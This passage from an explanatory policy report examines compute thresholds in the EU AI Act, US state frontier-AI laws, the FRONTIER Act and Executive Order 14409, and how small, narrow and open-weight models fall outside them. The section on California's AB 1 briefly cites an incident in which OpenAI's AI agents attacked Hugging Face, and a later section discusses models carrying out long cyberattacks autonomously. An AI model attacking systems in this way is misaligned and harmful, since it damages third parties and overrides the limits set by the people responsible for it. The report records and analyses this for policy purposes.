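# Whether rules for frontier AI should reach small, narrow and open-weight models

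## Training compute, model size and what counts as small, narrow or open-weight

Frontier AI regulation governs frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governments started writing it in 2023, mostly because they worried that such models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons, or that developers could lose control of them. Most of these laws use a compute threshold, which covers models based on the amount of computation used to train them. A few use a capability threshold, which covers models based on what they can do in tests, regardless of the computation used to train them. Both can exclude small models, models built for one task, and models that anyone can download. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the law should exclude them, partly because of confusion about what the thresholds measure.

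*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) sets out the two best-known compute thresholds: 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26, ten times higher, in California's SB 53. The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, meaning able to do many different tasks.

### Counting the operations

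A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. During training, a computer feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens (a common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. This stage, called pre-training, uses trillions of tokens. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills, such as coding, in a stage called post-training.

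Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. It measures the amount of work done rather than speed, and a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, the chip would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

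Outsiders rarely know how long a developer's chips ran, but they often know how big the model is and how much text went into it. From those two numbers they can estimate the rest:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

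The formula specifies "active" parameters because many newer models are not dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how this works in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one in eighteen, are active for any given token. The idle parameters require no arithmetic, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of about a dozen open models, puts only the active ones into the formula.

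Three older models illustrate the arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of a family that Meta released in July 2024, has 8 billion parameters, all of them active. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training text at about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's family, is dense and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure Meta reports.

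| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

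A model can fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP without being small. DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, yet its training compute is about a third of that threshold, while the Llama model's is well above it. For a dense model with the same 671 billion parameters as DeepSeek-V3, trained on the same text, the formula gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well over the threshold.

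A more recent model from the same company comes much closer to the line. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, which is 3% short of 10^25. Whether the model is below the line depends on what else is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a big model. The AI Act counts everything that makes the model more capable before release. An extra 1% would leave DeepSeek-V4 under the line, but an extra 14% would put it over. Those percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put more computation into post-training, so the formula alone is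 not a reliable way to tell which side of the line a model this close is on.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of up to 30%, but the two can differ by much more than that. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the hardware method. To reach that figure by the formula, the model would have had to train on over 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the same set of examples. Perhaps the chips ran well below the 50% of top speed that the Commission assumed. With a more ordinary 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts the model below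 the 10^23 line.

### Small, narrow and open-weight

"Small", "narrow" and "open-weight" describe different properties, and a model can have any combination of them, though people often use the words as if they described one kind of model.

A small model has fewer than about 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a consumer computer or a single chip. This cut-off is a rule of thumb based on how much memory the hardware has. At two bytes per parameter, 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the total to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. The cut-off applies to the total number of parameters because the machine has to store the inactive ones too. The lighter version of *DeepSeek-V4* is therefore not small, because it has 284 billion parameters in all, although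 only 13 billion are active and it takes little compute to run for its size.

A model's size does not determine its training compute, because developers can train a small model on a great deal of text. The European Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that exceeds 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and one with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below that level. *UberWeb* lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a Chinese model family, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Still, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need some 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European line for systemic risk, and Qwen3 used 36 trillion. In practice, small models nearly always fall below that line, as do many models that are not small.

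A narrow model is built for a single task or a single kind of data, whatever its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives playing chess and classifying animal species as examples, and contrasts them with general-purpose AI (usually called a "foundation model" in US state laws). A narrow model can take a lot of computation to train. The European Commission gives the example of a hypothetical speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, more than was used to train Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Lawmakers have sometimes been more cautious about models trained on a particular kind of data. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

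Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (most of these parameters are called weights). "Open source" is a stricter term that also covers things like the code and the training data, and a licence that lets people use them freely, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people still disagree about exactly what it requires. All three models in the table above are open-weight, but only one is small. When Rahman wrote in 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was the published open model with the most training compute, so no such model had yet reached 10^26.

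### What compute stands in for

Lawmakers care about harm, but nobody can measure a model's potential for harm before it exists. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, because they have to book chips and budget for a large run. They can give a regulator that rough estimate beforehand, and the company that rents out the chips can help check the figure afterwards. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of training text in a single number, which was part of its appeal for the European Commission. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a high compute threshold mostly spares universities and small firms.

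Training compute is linked to harm indirectly. Using more compute well lowers a model's error rate in predicting text, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring more ability at real tasks, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, which could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. More ability makes more harm possible, depending on who uses the model and for what. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

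Some sources of a model's capability add little to its training compute count. One is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model picks up some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model, but must count the compute used to generate private training text.

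Another is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when someone runs it. A model that can work for longer on a problem often gets further. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated corporate network where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete an attack, and none could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. Running a model takes only about two operations per active parameter per token, so 30 million tokens would take a model like DeepSeek-V3 roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute.

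A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its results. A better scaffold can make the same model more capable without further training.

### Four ways to fall outside a frontier rule

A model can fall outside a frontier rule because it was trained with too little compute, its purpose is too narrow, its developer is too small, or the law exempts open-weight models. People arguing about "exempting small models" often mix up these grounds, since several may apply to the same model.

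Training compute alone puts DeepSeek-V3 below the 10^25 line. The transcription model is not general-purpose, so the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it even if its developer spent far more on training. Some laws also reserve their duties, or the heavier ones, for companies above a certain revenue. A start-up and a large company could therefore train identical models and face different obligations.

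The exception for open-weight models is usually narrower than its name suggests. Under the AI Act, it removes some documentation duties, and only for models that are released under a free and open-source licence and that developers do not charge for. It does not cover models classed as posing a systemic risk, so a new model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would ordinarily not qualify.

Each gap needs a different remedy. Lowering the European training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 floating-point operations would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 8B. It also would not affect the transcription model or a company that is exempt because its revenue is too low.

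## Which models today's laws and bills reach

As of December 2026, every frontier AI law signed by a US governor sets the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. None of them covers a model trained with less, however capable it is. The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act start at 10^25 operations, and two bills that California lawmakers introduced on 7 December would also start at that level. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a model's skill at cyberattacks instead of training compute, but participation is voluntary.

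| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Only general-purpose models? | Developer-size test | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^23 as an indicator of generality, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Yes | None | Free of some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Yes | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No exemption |
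| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | Same as California | No exemption |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | Same as California | No exemption |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee | 10^26, and officials could only raise it | Yes | Three tiers, by revenue and spending | No exemption |
| California AB 1 | Bill, just introduced | 10^25 | Yes (it amends SB 53) | More duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | No exemption in its author's summary |
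| California SB 27 | Bill, just introduced | 10^25 | Yes | Main limits apply above $1 billion a year in frontier research spending | No exemption in published analysis |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | None; a classified cyber benchmark | No | None | Order silent; reportedly left out in practice |

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. All must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce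 them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

A model legally counts as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Those qualities are hard to measure, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines add an indicator. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

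The guidelines' speech-transcription model meets the indicator because its output is text, but it still isn't general-purpose. A model that only plays chess, or only models the weather, doesn't meet the indicator even if it is trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it produces none of the listed kinds of output. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile for its compute.

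The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that the model is an exception. People often confuse this threshold with the lower one for counting as a general-purpose model at all. Crowell & Moring's legal guide, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, gives 10^25 as the threshold for general-purpose models, but the indicator for that category is 10^23 FLOP.

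The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. In principle, this lets the EU reach a small model with dangerous abilities without changing the threshold. Narrow models remain excluded, even dangerous ones, because only a model that passes the Act's generality test can be classed as posing systemic risk.

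A developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to provide technical documentation or information for companies building on the model, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the guidelines, a research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that adds restrictions for companies with many users. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, so it probably wouldn't qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

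The Commission's guidelines also make a company that modifies someone else's model take on a developer's duties once the modification uses one third of the compute used to train the original. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the cutoff is 2.4 × 10^23, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Companies that adapt a model to their own work use a tiny fraction of that. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk.

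### California, New York and Illinois

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

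A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A narrow model is therefore not covered, even if its training takes ten times the threshold. The developer's intention also matters, because the second condition concerns what the model is designed for. There is no list of examples like the Commission's to help with borderline cases.

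California's legislature found that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need further legislation, according to the text of the law reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both criteria favour definitions based on compute over those based on tests of what a model can do.

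Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which the legislature passed in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that the amendments bring it closer to California's law. New York had originally defined large developers by compute, but the final version uses California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A lab that spends heavily on training but earns little can now avoid the additional duties. The law also exempts academic research and applies only to models developed or operated in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

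The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 10^26 threshold, generality test and revenue test as California's law, and adds audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a published safety framework or an annual audit until 2028.

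Every frontier developer in Illinois must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers face civil penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations therefore has these duties but doesn't face these penalties.

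The Illinois law has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights requires a transparency report, just as selling access does. The safety framework has to cover theft protection only for "unreleased" weights. The lack of an exemption has had little effect so far, because no published open-weight model had reached 10^26 when Rahman surveyed them in 2026.

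For models below the threshold, Illinois only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their own foundation models. This encouragement doesn't extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

The state laws are less clear about who is responsible for a modified model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which seems to make the result a frontier model in California. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the frontier-model threshold, and neither company has. Read literally, the law would cover the model but give nobody duties for it, though a court or regulator might well read it differently. An Illinois Senate amendment, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would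 have addressed the question in that state. Under the amendment, an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model would have counted as a frontier developer only if it met the definition for the modified version. The final text doesn't include this wording.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a reasonable defence of the transparency duties but not of the compute threshold, a fixed number that becomes outdated in the same way. Other states may adopt similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, alongside the three laws.

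### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. Their announcement presents it as part of a larger plan called the Great American AI Act (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill has the same compute threshold and three-part generality test as the state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

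Its developer-size test is more elaborate, with three tiers. Any frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. A "large" one, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and a registration with the Commerce Department. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer has to meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier, so a lab that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would be in the lowest one.

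The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. Cheaper hardware is a better reason to raise one, since it lets more ordinary developers cross it. The Under Secretary could respond to cheaper hardware by raising the threshold, but lowering it in response to better algorithms would take a new act of Congress.

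The bill's definitions don't exempt open-weight models, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention an exemption either. The bill gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and later released its weights might therefore have to produce a second transparency report. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would be much less effective for an open-weight model, because it could stop the developer from distributing the model but wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

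The bill's largest effect would be to stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Since regulators couldn't lower the federal threshold, the bill would probably fix 10^26 as the lowest threshold in the country for those duties.

For now, that looks some way off. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, listed nothing after the bill was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. If the bill hasn't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The broader Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten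 Rules* (2026) reports that it is still a discussion draft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also been circulating its own draft bill in Congress.

### California's two new bills

Meanwhile, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in California's legislature on 7 December 2026. The bill would rewrite and strengthen SB 53. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the text and reports that it would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25. In *RTFB* (2026), he supports the bill as long as some technical problems are fixed.

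AB 1 would place its strongest duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever they earn, according to a summary from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). A well-funded lab with no product could avoid the heavier duties under SB 53 but not under AB 1. The heavier duties in AB 1 include accepting state-assigned evaluators who would work inside the company. The bill would also require developers to report more incidents. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it's unclear under current law whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

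SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, aims to slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a company's computing power that it can use for frontier AI research. The other would make the company wait a set period before using a new frontier model to help with that research. The bill leaves both the cap and the waiting period blank. The limits would apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months.

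Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but one of their two main criticisms is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its AI research with a model just under that threshold. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a newly trained model of this size can probably outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. The spending test has a similar weakness, because it counts only research on models above the threshold. The exemption would most benefit the billion-dollar developers that the bill is meant to restrain, although people usually defend exemptions for models with little training compute as a way to spare universities and start-ups. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

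Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

### A line based on cyber ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and decide how well a model must perform to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

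The order contains no compute threshold, generality test or developer-size test. As worded, it could cover an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes exploits, but might not cover a huge model with mediocre cyber skills. Cyber ability is the only danger it measures, so it might not cover a model that helped someone design a pathogen.

Designation also has limited consequences. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, but both steps are voluntary. The order rules out using this part to require a licence or approval for developing or releasing models.

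The government finished the framework for these reviews by its August 2026 deadline but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the threshold is classified too, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The secrecy keeps attackers from learning exactly what the government tests for, but it also means most developers can't work out for themselves whether a model would qualify. With a compute threshold, they could at least estimate this.

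The order and the framework seem to differ on open weights. The order doesn't mention them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the government's briefing told her that it hadn't clearly defined either of the last two conditions. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, though some companies that work with them don't know whether they could submit one.

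The exclusion spares smaller and open-weight developers a review, and some observers think it helps companies trying to catch up. Nolan reports that others worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The order gives them some reason to worry, because it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers outside the framework could therefore lose customers.

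### Five models under the rules

The table below applies these rules to five models as if their developers were releasing them now. "10^26 rules" means the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, and "10^25 bills" means AB 1 and SB 27.

| Model | EU AI Act | 10^26 rules | 10^25 bills | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP | Covered as general-purpose, with light duties | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
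| A company's narrow fine-tune of that model | The company takes on no model-developer duties | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not |
| Leading Chinese open-weight model, about 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose; systemic risk depends on the exact count | Not covered | Depends on the exact count | Reportedly left out |
| Protein model, about 10^24 FLOP | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Almost certainly not |
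| Leading closed model, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Covered, with presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Model covered; some duties depend on spending | Covered if it meets the classified threshold, but voluntary |

The small open-weight model has the same training compute as Llama 3.1 8B. It would need about 14 times as much to reach 10^25 operations and about 140 times as much to reach 10^26, so disputes over what counts towards the US thresholds don't affect it. The developer's size doesn't change this. Meta easily passes every state's revenue test, but the resulting duties concern frontier models, which this model is not. In Europe, the uncertainty is about paperwork, some of which a fully open licence would remove. A licence with restrictions like Llama's probably would not. The Commission could in theory designate the model as posing systemic risk, but it would have to do so based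 on the model's abilities or reach, because its training compute is so far below the threshold.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of claims documents. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 million operations, or 4.8 × 10^18, which is one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would give the insurer a model developer's duties in the EU. The AI Act's separate rules on some uses of AI could still apply to what the insurer does with the model. The answer would be the same if someone fine-tuned the model for hacking instead. Only the executive order addresses that difference, and it's unclear whether a private fine-tune would count as "closed" or a specialised model as state of the art.

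The Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4, is the hardest case. Its pre-training alone used just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on how much compute later training added. It couldn't use the open-source exemption if it did, but it might have only light duties if it fell just short. The Commission's margin of error is wide enough that an honest developer could report a figure on either side. Newer Chinese models may be clearly over the threshold.

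AB 1 and SB 27 would face the same counting problem, and their heavier duties also depend on spending figures that outsiders may not have. California might struggle to enforce either bill against a company with no staff or assets in the state. Nolan points out that the executive order's framework seems to leave out the open-weight releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

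The protein model was trained with ten times the compute that the EU treats as an indicator of a general-purpose model. But it probably falls outside that category, because it produces protein sequences or structures rather than text, images or video, and does only a few related tasks. A developer who combined it with a language model, so that people could use it in English, would have a weaker case for leaving it out of the category. The Act's exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research might apply even to the combined model. In the US, the protein model meets neither the compute test nor the generality test, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not bring it in. The executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had a lower threshold for biological models and would have required the developer to report it.

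The closed model is the only one of the five clearly at the frontier, but the three state laws do not cover it. This case is plausible, since Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. If the closed model's developer had also trained a model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer, but its main duties would cover only that other model.

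Outsiders would struggle to check whether the closed model was above 10^26 operations, because companies rarely publish their training compute. The Commission counts compute used to generate private training text, but the California and Illinois definitions mention only training, fine-tuning and other material modifications, which leaves some room for interpretation. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, on text that took another 2 × 10^25 to generate, would be over the threshold only if the state counted both.

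## The case for exempting small models

An 8-billion-parameter model is far below every compute threshold in current US frontier laws and bills, and many people in government, industry and research think such models should stay outside the rules. Their reasons fit together into an argument with five steps, though it is a composite and most of them make only part of it:

1. Frontier rules exist to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals or power grids across a country.
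2. To cause a catastrophe by hacking, a model would have to run a long attack by itself.
3. Small models can't do this at present.
4. Small models do contribute to lesser harms, such as fraud, but criminal law, product liability and the rules for particular industries already cover those.
5. Frontier duties on small models would therefore cost a lot and prevent little.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue mainly from cost. They assume the cyber premise (steps 2 and 3) without stating it. Executive Order 14409 comes closer to stating it because it relies on a test of cyber ability. But a small model could pass that test, so the order supports an exemption only while step 3 is true.

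### Why the length of an attack matters

If a model can only do one step of an attack, such as writing malicious code or a convincing email, a skilled person still has to plan the attack and do the rest, so the number of skilled attackers limits the number of attacks. A model that can complete an attack alone removes that limit, because one person can run thousands of copies.

A weaker model should also struggle most with long attacks. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the attack 37% of the time (0.99^100), while one that does so 95% of the time will complete it 0.6% of the time.

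Real attacks leave more room for error than this. A model can detect a mistake and try again, and a good scaffold helps it do so. An attacker can also try many targets. Someone who ran the weaker model against 500 similar networks would have about a 95% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts were independent. The premise is therefore more convincing for an attack on one well-defended target than for attacks on whoever happens to be vulnerable.

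### What ordinary law covers

Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever software the criminal uses, and a medical device has to meet the same safety rules whether the model inside it is large or small. People can sue over harm from faulty products. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, and notes that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

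Heim and Koessler think other regulation deals only partly with risky models below a compute threshold. One gap is that the EU's new liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include some open-weight models. Negligence law may leave another gap. Courts ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that they could treat training compute as a sign of foreseeability. A developer could then argue that a small model's low compute made the harm unforeseeable, which would weaken liability where step 4 relies on it.

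These gaps matter less for ordinary fraud than for a catastrophe. The police can pursue a fraudster, but no developer of a small model is likely to have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Step 4 is fairly safe as long as step 3 holds.

### Compute as a first filter

An exemption for small models will sometimes let through a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler accept this because they would use a compute threshold as a first filter, to decide which models get a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needed. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them later if they proved unnecessary. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute.

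A first filter has to use something that regulators can measure easily and early. Capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they take more work and developers can't run them until the model exists. The number of users also helps indicate risk, but nobody knows it before release.

A high compute threshold also exempts developers with little money. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whose two lead authors work at the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that regulators can use one to target potentially dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers".

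How high the threshold should be depends partly on what the rules require of models above it. If they require only a notice and some standard tests, including a harmless model by mistake costs its developer little, and a low threshold is easy to justify. The same mistake is expensive if the developer has to pay for an annual audit. The filter argument is therefore a better reason to exempt small models from audits than from notices.

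The filter can also miss improvements made after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise a model's capabilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, but Heim and Koessler would still count only its pre-training compute.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

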